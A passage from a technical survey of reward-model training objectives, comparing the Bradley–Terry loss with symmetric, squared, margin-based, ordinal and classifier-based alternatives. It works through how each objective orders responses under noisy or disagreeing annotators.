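This is an increasing function of R, so whichever reward model has the lowest loss on the original labels also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones. The argument works for any set of candidate models, however limited.

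The BT loss lacks this property. Since log(1 + e^u) = log(1 + e^{−u}) + u, flipping labels at rate ε changes the expected loss on an example from ℓ(u) to ℓ(u) + εu. The extra term penalises large gaps in the right direction. For a single pair, this shrinks the best gap but doesn't reverse it. If the first response is preferred with probability p = 0.7 and ε = 0.2, it wins 62% of the noisy comparisons, and the best gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A reward model that can fit every pair separately therefore keeps the correct order under any calibrated loss.

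When labels are noisy, minimising the Bradley–Terry (BT) loss may not give the correct order if the reward model is limited in the scores it can produce. Take three equally common pairs in which the first response is always better. Reward model A can only produce score gaps in the ratio 20 : 1 : 1, and reward model B can only produce gaps in the ratio 10 : 10 : −1, so B always gets the third pair wrong. With clean labels, scaling up A's scores brings its BT loss arbitrarily close to zero, while B's cannot fall below 0.31. After 20% of labels flip, A's largest gap must stay small to keep the loss low, which leaves its other two gaps near zero. A's lowest possible BT loss is then 0.61 and B's is 0.58, so minimising the BT loss selects B, while minimising the sigmoid loss still selects A.

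This robustness has drawbacks. A symmetric loss satisfies ℓ(u) = K − ℓ(−u), so if it is convex, it is also concave and must be a straight line. The unhinged loss is therefore the only convex option, up to shifting and rescaling, and it has no minimum unless something else limits the scores. The other symmetric losses have gradients that vanish on badly misordered pairs. At u = −5, the gradient has size 0.99 under the BT loss but 0.007 under the sigmoid loss. Nearly ignoring such a pair helps if its label is wrong, but if the label is right, training hardly corrects the reward model's mistake. In Nishimori and colleagues' simulations, the sigmoid and ramp losses nonetheless kept more of their accuracy under noise than the BT loss did.

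Annotators' errors can also be one-sided, for example if they tend to favour whichever answer appears first. Nishimori and colleagues reduce this case to the symmetric one. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both the gap and the label, so az and the loss stay the same. One can therefore imagine swapping each pair on the toss of a fair coin. Let π be the share of pairs in which the first response is truly better, and let ε₊ and ε₋ be the error rates on those pairs and on the rest. After the swaps, both labels have the error rate

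$$\varepsilon = \pi\,\varepsilon_+ + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_-$$

In their illustration, the first response is better in 80% of pairs. Annotators label all of those pairs correctly and get half of the others wrong, which gives a symmetric error rate of 10%.

The reduction also requires that the two groups of pairs be otherwise alike. This assumption is reasonable for a bias towards the first position if positions are assigned at random. It fails for another case that Nishimori and colleagues mention, in which annotators favour GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. Those errors all occur in pairs where GPT-3 wrote the better answer, and swapping positions does not spread them over other pairs.

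A more general formula shows what happens then. Let s be the label that the true reward implies and let ξ be the annotator's accuracy on the pair. For a symmetric loss, the expected value is

$$\xi\,\ell(sz) + (1-\xi)\big(K-\ell(sz)\big) = (2\xi-1)\,\ell(sz) + (1-\xi)K$$

Each pair is weighted in proportion to 2ξ − 1, as it is in the agreement objective, where ξ is the probability that annotators order the pair correctly. If annotators are right on 60% of the pairs where GPT-3 did better and on all the others, each of those pairs gets a fifth of the weight of any other pair. The loss still favours the correct order on every pair, but a model that can't order them all correctly will make errors on the low-weight pairs first. If annotators always choose GPT-4, the pairs where GPT-3 did better get negative weight, and the loss rewards the wrong order on them. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge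 that their guarantee requires errors that don't depend on the pair.

### Fixed target gaps

Developers of direct preference optimization and similar methods explored other losses before Sun and colleagues made their argument for reward models. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) starts from the general objective of maximising the average of Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty with weight τ. Here p is the probability that people prefer the model's response to a comparison response, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the BT model holds, setting Ψ(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) gives the usual reinforcement learning objective. Under this choice, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases Ψ by about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

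Azar and colleagues choose Ψ(p) = p instead, which leads to a squared loss. If h is the log of the policy's odds between the chosen and rejected responses, minus the same quantity for the reference model, they minimise

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

The squared loss sets a finite target for every comparison and does not assume that choices follow the BT model. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and everyone prefers the first. The logistic version of direct preference optimization gives the first response a probability of 1 for any τ, because a unanimous preference requires an infinite reward gap under the BT model. The squared loss gives it a probability of σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10.

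With one label per pair, every training pair looks as if all annotators agreed, so only early stopping, regularisation or the network's limited flexibility keeps the BT loss from widening the reward gaps indefinitely. Azar and colleagues suggest that this affects separate reward models less because they underfit in practice. The squared loss, by contrast, penalises gaps larger than the target. With a target of 1, a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a wrongly ordered pair with a gap of −1.

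Tang and colleagues allow any convex loss ℓ with a negative slope at zero. They prove that minimising such a loss directly over the language model gives the same optimum as training a reward model with it and then solving the KL-regularised problem exactly. They also show that, when gaps are small, smooth losses with positive curvature at zero behave like the squared loss apart from a change of scale. The scale factor for the logistic loss is 2, which is why its best gap (0.85) is about twice that of the squared loss (0.4).

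They tested six losses on a summarisation task, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model instead of human judges. All six reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences from the starting model. The best penalty weight, β, was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. These were direct preference methods, so the result is only weak evidence about the accuracy of separate reward models. But it supports the view that the losses differ largely in scale, which tuning β can correct for.

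The same applies to the simplest kind of margin, a fixed required gap m. The hinge loss with a margin is max(0, m − u), which equals m · max(0, 1 − u/m). Tripling m therefore triples the scores that minimise the loss and leaves their order unchanged, unless the training setup also penalises large scores. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a report on a family of reward models, lists this loss and a squared version among the alternatives its developers compared with the BT loss.

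### Margins and weights that depend on the annotator's rating

A margin that varies between pairs does more than set the units. Some annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, and developers have used these ratings in two main ways. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma(u - m)$$

In the larger of the two versions that Meta tested, m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure. *UltraFeedback* (2023) uses the same formula for data with numerical ratings, with m equal to the difference between the two ratings, rescaled to at most 1. The alternative is to multiply the loss by a weight w:

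$$-w\log\sigma(u)$$

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, attribute this form to the HelpSteer2 project, which used weights of 3, 2 and 1.

The gradients show how the two forms differ. A gradient step widens the gap by an amount proportional to σ(m − u) with a margin and to w·σ(−u) with a weight:

| Current gap u | Plain BT loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
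| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.007 |

A weight of 3 has the same effect as putting the comparison in the dataset three times. It triples the push at every gap, so the increase is largest for pairs still in the wrong order. A margin barely changes the push on those pairs, because it was already close to its maximum of 1. The margin mainly keeps the push strong after the order is right. For a large positive gap, a margin of m is equivalent to a weight of $e^m$, so a margin of 3 acts like a weight of about 20. If every pair had one label and its gap could move freely, after long training a margin of 3 would add 3 to a pair's gap, while a weight of 3 would add only ln 3, or about 1.1.

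A weight and a margin also lead to different best gaps when annotators disagree. Suppose that 70% of annotators choose the first response, 30% choose the second, and all of them rate their choice "significantly better". With a weight of 3, the best gap is still 0.85, since the weight multiplies the loss for both choices equally. With a margin of 3, it rises to 3.29. The sigmoid of that gap is 0.96, which no longer matches the observed frequency of 0.7. Consistent with this, *Llama 2* reports that the margin made the reward model's scores more extreme.

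Both forms can reverse the majority's choice. Suppose 40% of annotators find the first response significantly better and 60% find the second slightly better. With weights of 3 and 1, every 100 annotators count as 120 votes for the first response and 60 for the second, so the first gets the higher score. With margins of 3 and 1, the second response stays ahead by about 0.4. But if the 60% had called their choice negligibly better, with a margin of 0, the first response would lead by about 0.5. Whether such a reversal is an error depends on whether a strong preference should count for more than a weak one, which cannot be determined from the annotators' choices alone.

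Ratings thus restore some of the scale information that a record of choices omits. A developer who uses them is training the reward model to learn more than the correct order, although the numbers 3, 2 and 1 are guesses. Afsharrad and colleagues object that neither formula comes from a model of how people assign ratings, and that the margins or weights must be retuned whenever the rating scale changes.

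### Ratings as probabilities

A third approach converts the rating into a target probability q and uses the BT loss for both possible choices:

$$-q\log\sigma(z) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-z)$$

With targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four ratings, the best gaps are 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, which are finite even if each pair has a single label. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that using such targets is correct if the targets that annotators supply for a pair average to the true choice probability. Because the loss is linear in q, its expected value is then the same as with binary choices, and so is the best reward model. Ratings also have lower variance than binary labels. If 75% of people would choose a response, a single binary label is 0 or 1, while a single rating that stands for 0.75 is exact.

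To meet the condition, they propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Without that instruction, the rating may measure something else. For example, everyone might agree that an answer with one fewer typo is slightly better. The choice probability would then be close to 1, and a target of 0.75 would be too low.

Afsharrad and colleagues avoid fixed numbers by extending the noisy-evaluation account behind the BT model. The annotator perceives the true gap plus a random error and reports the interval in which the result falls. If an interval runs from $c_1$ to $c_2$, the probability of its rating is

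$$\sigma(c_2 - z) - \sigma(c_1 - z)$$

Suppose the boundaries are at 0, 1 and 2, leaving out ties, and the score gap is 1. The annotator then prefers the first response strongly with probability 0.27, moderately with 0.23 and slightly with 0.23, and prefers the second with 0.27. With a single boundary at 0, the formula reduces to the BT model. Training learns the boundaries together with the scores, so the data determine how much larger a gap "significantly better" implies than "slightly better". If the reward model puts every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and boundaries by ever larger numbers keeps lowering the loss, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a regularisation term to stop the scale from growing without limit.

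## Training an ordinary classifier on single responses

All the losses above depend on the gap between two scores, but Sun and colleagues also propose a method that trains on single responses. A developer splits every labelled pair into two examples, labels the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, and trains any binary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the response. For a new response, this win-probability classifier outputs the probability p that an annotator would choose it, and the reward is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).

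### The method on three pairs

Suppose the classifier knows only whether a response cites a source, and annotators have judged three pairs:

| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cites a source | no source |
| 2 | cites a source | no source |
| 3 | no source | cites a source |

Splitting the pairs gives six examples. The three responses that cite a source are labeled 1, 1 and 0, so the best-fitting classifier gives them a probability of 2/3 and a logit of 0.69. The three without a source are labeled 0, 0 and 1, so they get a probability of 1/3 and a logit of −0.69. Best-of-N with these scores returns a response that cites a source whenever the batch contains one.

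On the same pairs and the same feature, the BT loss learns a gap of 0.69, because responses with a source won two thirds of the comparisons. The classifier learns a gap of 1.39, which gives the same order but is twice as large. If a developer put the classifier's gap into the BT formula, the formula would predict that the response with a source wins 80% of the time instead of 67%.

### From errors on responses to errors on pairs

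When a BT reward model predicts that one response in a pair wins, it also predicts that the other loses. The classifier makes a separate prediction for each response, so it may predict that both win. Sun and colleagues describe this as dropping a constraint that the classifier can learn from enough data.

Let H(y) be +1 if the classifier predicts that an annotator would choose y, and −1 otherwise, and let a again be the annotator's label, +1 for $y_1$ and −1 for $y_2$. The classifier gets the whole pair right if $H(y_1) = a$ and $H(y_2) = -a$. The probability that it gets at least one of the two wrong is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities:

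$$P\big(H(y_1)\neq a \text{ or } H(y_2)\neq -a\big) \;\le\; P\big(H(y_1)\neq a\big) + P\big(H(y_2)\neq -a\big)$$

When the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, it gives the chosen one a positive logit and the rejected one a negative logit, so their order matches the annotator's choice. A classifier that mislabels 10% of chosen responses and 10% of rejected ones therefore orders at least 80% of pairs as the annotators did.

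Sun and colleagues print this inequality with equals signs where it needs "not equal" signs. Their version limits agreement to at most the sum of the two separate agreement rates. That is true, but raising an upper limit on agreement does not raise agreement, so the argument works only for errors.

Even the corrected bound is loose. Suppose annotators never make mistakes and the pairs are random. A response better than a fraction u of the pool wins with probability u, so the best possible classifier mislabels it with probability equal to the smaller of u and 1 − u. The average error rate is 25%, and the bound allows up to half of all pairs to be in the wrong order. Yet the classifier's logit, ln(u/(1 − u)), increases with u and therefore orders every pair correctly.

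A similar inequality holds for the smooth losses that developers actually minimise. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove it for direct preference optimization, but the algebra is the same for any scores:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) \;<\; -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The left side is the BT loss on a pair, and the right side is the classifier's loss summed over the pair's two responses. Exponentiating gives $1 + e^{r_l - r_w}$ on the left and $(1+e^{-r_w})(1+e^{r_l})$ on the right, which is larger by $e^{-r_w} + e^{r_l}$, so a low classifier loss guarantees a low BT loss. With noisy labels, neither loss can get close to zero, and the scores that minimise one need not minimise the other, as the gaps of 1.39 and 0.69 show.

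The gap between the classifier's loss and the BT loss depends on the level of the scores. If the good response scores 2.0 and the bad one 1.0, the BT loss is 0.31 and the classifier's loss is 1.44. Lowering both scores by 1.5 leaves the BT loss unchanged but cuts the classifier's loss to 0.95. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract from each score a running estimate of the midpoint between the average scores of good and bad responses. In their tests, this shift clearly improved the language models they trained.

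### The odds of beating a random opponent

The classifier never sees the opponent, so the best it can do is to predict how often a response wins against the opponents it tends to meet. If choices follow the BT model and a response has true reward r, this probability is

$$P(\text{win}) = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\sigma(r - r_j)\big]$$

where $r_j$ is the reward of a random opponent. The classifier's logit estimates the log-odds of this event. The BT score has a similar reading: Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, points out that, with average scores set to zero, $e^r$ is the odds of beating the average player. Beating a random player is different. If half the opponents have a reward of 2 and half have −2, a response with a reward of 1 beats an average opponent 73% of the time but a random one only 61% of the time.

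Sun and colleagues relate the two quantities through Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The win probability against one opponent is $e^r/(e^r+e^{r_j})$, which is convex in $e^{r_j}$. Hence

$$P(\text{win}) \;\ge\; \frac{e^r}{e^r + \mathbb{E}[e^{r_j}]}$$

Converting both sides to log-odds gives a bound on the logit s:

$$s \;\ge\; r - C, \qquad C = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_j}\big]$$

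A lower bound cannot establish the order of responses, because a weak response's logit might be far above its bound. A simpler argument establishes the order when all responses face the same pool of opponents. A response with a higher reward is more likely to beat each opponent, so its average chance of winning is also higher. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) states that ordering by reward and ordering by average chance of winning are equivalent for any strictly increasing link between score gaps and choice probabilities. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) cites Sun and colleagues and uses both the ordering and the lower bound to justify ranking responses by a classifier's logit during a tree search.

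A shared pool preserves the order but compresses the gaps. Write q for the probability of beating a particular opponent and p for its average. When r rises by a small amount, the logit rises by that amount times

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{p(1-p)}$$

which never exceeds 1 and falls as the opponents become more varied. With opponents at 2 and −2, responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 have logits of 0, 0.45 and 1.83. In the earlier example the classifier's gap was too large, because responses with a source only met responses without one and the two kinds did not share a pool. The scale of the logits therefore depends on who met whom, as well as on the rewards.

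### Tree models and unpaired data

The main practical gain is that developers can choose any classifier. Sun and colleagues write that the BT loss needs a network that scores both responses with the same weights, so they could only use a neural network with it. For the classifier, they also used LightGBM, a library that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They overstate this difference, since ranking software for search has long trained such trees on pairwise losses. But a developer can use a standard classification tool without modifying it, and in their simulations the classifiers usually did better than models trained with the BT loss.

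A classifier can also learn from data that never came in pairs, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers. But it can then learn to predict the label from the topic of the prompt without learning what makes an answer good. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a language model writes well and codes badly, so most thumbs-up come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down from coding prompts. They correct for this by weighting each thumbs-down example by how common its prompt is in the thumbs-up data relative to the thumbs-down data, which they estimate with a small text-embedding model and logistic regression. Splitting pairs into single responses avoids the problem because every prompt appears once with each label.

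### Strong responses with stronger opponents

The guarantee of a correct order fails when responses face different opponents. Suppose a response with a true reward of 1 is compared only with opponents whose reward is 2, so it wins σ(−1), or 27%, of its comparisons. A response with a true reward of 0 that is compared only with opponents whose reward is −1 wins 73%. The classifier gives the better response a logit of −1 and the worse one a logit of +1, and more data of the same kind makes it more certain of this wrong order. The Jensen bound still holds for both responses, but C is 2 for the better one and −1 for the worse one, so the two bounds are not directly comparable.

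The BT loss can correct for this if something links the two groups. Suppose annotators also compare the responses with rewards of 2 and −1, and the better one wins 95% of the time, which implies a gap of 3. The response with reward 1 is one unit below the response with reward 2, and the response with reward 0 is one unit above the response with reward −1, so the BT scores put the two middle responses in the right order, one unit apart. The classifier's estimates for these two stay at 27% and 73%, because neither was in the new comparisons. Without such a link, the BT loss cannot order them either, since adding a constant to every score in one group does not change its predictions.

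In reward modelling, shared features usually provide the link. Suppose each of the four responses has a single feature equal to its true reward. In both kinds of pair, the response whose feature is one unit higher wins 73% of the time, so a model trained with the BT loss learns the correct weight of 1. A logistic classifier restricted to a linear function of the feature learns a weight of about 0.38, which also gives the correct order. But a decision tree is flexible enough to give each of the four values its own prediction, and it then fits the misleading win rates exactly and reproduces the reversal.

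Statisticians call this problem strength of schedule. Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, explain that counting wins is enough only if the match-ups carry no information about ability. They simulated 100 players with between 1,000 and 100,000 matches. Ranking players by win rate worked well when pairing was random but failed badly when players of similar ability were more likely to meet, in which case the BT likelihood was more robust. They also ranked 86 journals in statistics and econometrics, counting a citation from one journal to another as a win for the journal cited. The *Annals of Probability* came third under the BT likelihood and 13th by wins, while the *American Economic Review* came sixth under the BT likelihood and first by wins. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) reports shifts of three or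 four places for some algorithms and also attributes them to opponent strength. Nobody knows the true order of journals or recommender systems, so the simulation is better evidence that the BT ranking is more accurate.

How much this matters for a reward model depends on how the developer formed the pairs. If both responses to each prompt are random samples from one language model, all responses to that prompt face the same pool of opponents, so the classifier's target ranks them correctly. Best-of-N sampling requires only this ranking within each prompt. The ranking can be wrong when a dataset pairs the outputs of strong models with each other and those of weak models with each other, or when annotators compare each new version of a model only with itself. Choosing informative pairs can have the same effect. Based on their analysis of the BT loss, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses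 with fairly similar rewards, because the gap in reward is hard to estimate when one side almost always wins, but win rates are least reliable on this kind of data.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Even with random pairs, the pool of responses differs from prompt to prompt. Answers to an easy question may all be good, but they still win only half their comparisons on average. A logit of zero therefore means a response is about average for its prompt. The BT loss likewise leaves a constant for each prompt undetermined, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows. *WildReward* (2026) measured the consequence by checking how often good responses scored higher than bad ones across different queries. Conventional reward models trained with the BT loss did clearly worse than the paper's own model, which learned ratings on one common scale.

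One remedy is the cross-prompt comparison that Sun and colleagues study. The annotator sees two prompts, each with one response, and picks the better prompt-response pair. If the developer draws these pairs at random from the whole dataset, every response is compared against the same pool, so C is the same for all of them. The comparisons also determine the constants that the BT loss otherwise leaves undetermined.

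The paper's main argument for the practice is the theorem that annotators label such pairs more accurately on average. The theorem assumes that rewards within each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and that accuracy ξ is concave in the reward gap. The distribution must have the same shape for all prompts, though its centre and spread can differ. The proof first shows that moving the centres apart raises accuracy, then uses concavity to handle unequal spreads. The second step treats the difference between two rewards as having the same distribution as a rescaled single reward, which is true for Gaussian rewards but not for most other shapes.

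The conclusion nevertheless holds for any distribution of rewards. Let q be the share of a prompt's responses whose rewards fall inside a given window on the reward axis. Averaged over prompts, two responses both fall inside with probability $\mathbb{E}[q^2]$ if they share a prompt and $(\mathbb{E}[q])^2$ if their prompts are drawn independently. The difference is the variance of q, which is never negative, so same-prompt pairs share a window at least as often. If a window of width w slides along the whole axis, the positions at which it covers two responses with a reward gap of Δ have a total length of max(w − Δ, 0). This length is therefore, on average, at least as large for same-prompt pairs. Any increasing, concave ξ equals its upper limit minus a weighted sum of such lengths over different widths, with no negative weights, so average accuracy is at least as high across prompts as within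 them.

More accurate labels are not always more useful. Suppose rewards are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, the prompts' averages also have a standard deviation of 1, and annotators follow the BT model. Comparing responses across prompts instead of within one raises label accuracy from 72.5% to 77.8%, but the whole gain comes from differences between prompts. The share of labels that favour the response that is better relative to its own prompt's average falls from 72.5% to about 68%, and best-of-N depends only on this relative quality. A reward model sees the prompts and can learn their averages, but it has to use some of the labels to do so.

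*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses a formula for how much information a label provides to a linear BT reward model. The information grows with the product of the squared difference in features and p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. The term p(1 − p) is largest when both responses are equally likely to win and shrinks as labels become more accurate. For a single feature with a weight of 1, the product peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where annotators are right 92% of the time. At wider gaps, labels are more accurate but provide less information. This trade-off reconciles the theorem, which favours wide gaps, with Sun and colleagues' advice to compare responses that are fairly close.

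All of this assumes that people can compare answers to different prompts. Shen and colleagues argue that they can if each prompt-response pair has a single reward in the annotator's mind. Two answers should still be comparable, for example, when their prompts differ by one word but mean the same thing. But they concede that rewards may vary so much between prompts that what a model learns on one does not transfer to another.

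The annotator's task is less clear when the prompts have little in common. A correct answer to a simple sum could be better or worse than a half-finished proof of a hard result, depending on whether "better" means more useful to the person who asked, closer to the best possible answer, or more skilful. The theorem assumes that annotators make random errors around one true reward, so it does not apply when they choose different meanings. Harmfulness is probably easier to compare, since most people would rate instructions for building a bomb as more harmful than a rude reply, whatever the prompts were.

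Exam boards have tried something similar. In *The Accuracy and Validity of the Simplified Pairs Method of Comparative Judgement*, judges compared students' work on different versions of an exam to estimate which version was harder. The estimate closely matched the one from standard statistical methods in mathematics, but not in science. Possible reasons include differences in exam content and the particular judges. The judges also varied in how they reached their decisions.

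Some methods contrast responses to different prompts without asking anyone to compare them. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) uses existing labels to contrast chosen responses with rejected responses to related prompts, giving more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar. This avoids the question of what a person would mean by such a comparison, but it brings back the opponent-strength problem, because a response that beat a weak opponent counts as better than one that lost to a strong opponent.

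## Which order each objective reaches when annotators disagree

Unequal match-ups are not the only reason why a reward model can depart from the majority's choices. Even if annotators compare every pair equally often and the developer has unlimited data, different objectives can put the same responses in different orders. Take three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. Annotators prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons, A to C in 60% and B to C in 90%. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use these numbers in a proof. Three groups of perfectly consistent annotators can produce them:

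| Share of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 60% | A, B, C |
| 30% | B, C, A |
| 10% | C, B, A |

Most annotators prefer A to B and A to C, so A comes first in the majority order, which is A, B, C. But 40% of annotators rank A last, and none rank B last.

### Scores for the three responses

The order A, B, C matches (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or 70%, of annotations. Swapping A and B lowers this to (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3, or 63%, and the other four orders match at most 57%. A developer who could maximise agreement directly would therefore get A, B, C. The table shows the results of the smooth losses and the win-probability classifier when each response can have any score. C's score is set to zero in every row except the classifier's.

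| Objective | A | B | C | Order | Annotations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT loss | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 | B, A, C | 63% |
| Squared loss | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | B, A, C | 63% |
| Exponential loss | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0 | B, A, C | 63% |
| Win-probability classifier | 0.41 | 0.62 | −1.10 | B, A, C | 63% |
| Hinge loss | 1 | 1 | 0 | A and B tied, then C | 67% if a coin breaks the tie |
| Ramp loss (one of many solutions) | 2 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C | 70% |
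| Sigmoid loss | unbounded | unbounded | 0 | A, B, C | 70% |

The BT scores imply that A beats B with probability 0.464, A beats C with probability 0.736 and B beats C with probability 0.764. None of these is close to the observed 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, but the expected wins in one round of all three comparisons match the observed averages: 0.464 + 0.736 = 1.2 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C.

For the squared loss, the target gap on each pair is 2p − 1, which gives 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for A over C and 0.8 for B over C. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so no scores reach all three targets. The least-squares fit puts B ahead of A by 0.07. The classifier's scores are the logits of the win rates, which are 60% for A, (40% + 90%)/2 = 65% for B and 25% for C.

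The expected hinge loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores, one unit above C. Raising A from there by a small amount d lowers the loss on the pair A–B by 0.2d but raises it on A–C by 0.4d. Lowering B by d also lowers the loss on A–B by 0.2d but raises it on B–C by 0.8d. Lowering A or raising B increases the loss on both pairs that include the moved response.

When the scores of two responses differ by at least 1, the ramp loss on that pair is the share of annotators who chose the lower-scoring response. The average loss is 0.30 for the order A, B, C and 0.37 for B, A, C. As the gaps between scores grow, the average sigmoid loss approaches the same two values.

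With the BT scores, best-of-N returns B whenever a batch contains both A and B, although most annotators prefer A. Under KL-regularised reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, B's small lead of 0.15 makes the optimal policy multiply B's odds against A by about 4.

### Why Bradley–Terry scores follow win rates

The matching totals explain the BT order. Let D(z) be the probability that an opponent drawn from the comparison pool is response z, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z. The win rate, or Borda score, of y is

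$$W(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the voting rule behind this score in the 18th century. Now suppose that the developer draws both responses in each pair from D and that every response can have its own score. At the minimum of the BT loss, the derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. That derivative is D(y) times the difference between predicted and observed wins, so

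$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = W(y)$$

The left side has the form f(r(y)), where

$$f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(t-r(z)\big)$$

The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because the sigmoid is. One response therefore has a higher BT score than another exactly when it has a higher win rate. The sums include the comparison of y with itself, which counts as a tie on both sides. With these ties included, the win rates in the example are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so the order is still B, A, C.

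Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for reward models whose training data leave out something that influenced the choices, such as who made them. They also showed that penalizing squared scores does not change the order. The penalty matters when a response always wins, because its score would otherwise be infinite. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity itself, which is much older, to Zermelo, who assumed that the BT model was true. The derivation above does not assume this, so it describes what the BT loss does even when the model is wrong.

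The squared loss also ranks responses by win rate, because the scores that minimize it are a linear function of win rates when all pairs are equally common. The exponential loss happens to give the same order here, but the matching argument does not apply to it.

### Ideal gaps that do not add up

The example meets the assumptions under which Nishimori and colleagues claim that every classification-calibrated loss preserves the true order. Every pair appears in the data, and if the true reward ranks the responses A, B, C, annotators choose the better response in each pair more often than not. The BT loss is classification-calibrated, but it ranks B first.

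The proof fails here because no single set of scores gives every pair its ideal gap. For the BT loss, the ideal gaps are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 between A and B, 0.41 between A and C, and ln 9 = 2.20 between B and C. Any scores that match the ideal gaps for A–B and B–C put A ahead of C by 2.61. Nishimori and colleagues assume that some reward model attains the lowest possible loss over all functions, which here would require A to lead C by both 0.41 and 2.61.

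The ramp loss avoids the problem because any gap of 1 or more is ideal, so gaps of 1, 1 and 2 are all ideal together. The sigmoid loss avoids it in the limit, because all its ideal gaps are infinite. Symmetry does not explain this, because the unhinged loss is also symmetric, yet with a penalty on squared scores its solution is proportional to 0.4, 0.6 and −1.0 for A, B and C. That ranks them B, A, C, which is the win-rate order.

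Even the sigmoid loss may not produce the order A, B, C in practice. Near zero it is almost a straight line, so it behaves like the unhinged loss. In gradient descent with small steps from equal scores, B at first rises about 0.12 above A, and A passes B only once B is about 2.2 above C. A developer who stops training early, or who keeps the scores small, therefore ends up with B ranked first.

The BT loss finds the majority order whenever the response that most annotators prefer in each pair also has the higher overall win rate, even if the ideal gaps don't add up exactly. This condition always holds under Sun and colleagues' assumption that annotators share one true reward and choose more accurately when the reward gap is larger. The example breaks that assumption. If the true order were A, B, C, the gap between A and C would be the largest of the three, but annotators get that pair right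 only 60% of the time.

Rajkumar and Agarwal proved a general result of this kind in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data* (2014). With enough comparisons, both a version of the Borda count and maximum likelihood under the BT model reach an optimal ranking under a "low-noise" condition that is strictly weaker than the BT model. They also proposed an algorithm based on support vector machines that succeeds under an even weaker condition. Other guarantees require richer data. In *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2013), Duchi, Mackey and Jordan note that some ranking procedures are certain to find the best ranking eventually only if each person ranks all the items, which is rarely feasible.

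Developers can also get the majority order from the BT loss by changing the labels. If several people judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins all its comparisons in the training data, and B always beats C. Halpern and colleagues point out that this common preprocessing step replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. The step looks like noise removal, but it moves A from second place to first. It requires several votes per pair, and most preference datasets have only one.

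### How the choice of pairs changes the order

B owes its lead to C. It beats C much more often than A does, and this outweighs its loss to A if C turns up often enough. Let the three responses have shares α, β and γ of the comparison pool. The difference between the win rates of A and B is then

$$W(A) - W(B) = 0.1(\alpha+\beta) - 0.3\gamma$$

With the same annotators, A comes first if γ is below one quarter and B comes first if it is above.

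The BT order can also flip when the developer chooses pairs directly. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the BT scores become 1.14 for A, 1.06 for B and 0 for C. A and B tie when annotators compare them one and a half times as often as the other pairs. Maximal agreement, by contrast, puts A first at any positive frequencies, because the order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair.

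More data does not remove this dependence. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of annotators who follow the BT model. One group assigns three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns them 3, 9 and 4. The second response scores higher than the first when the third makes up 2% of the pool, but lower when the third's share is 4%.

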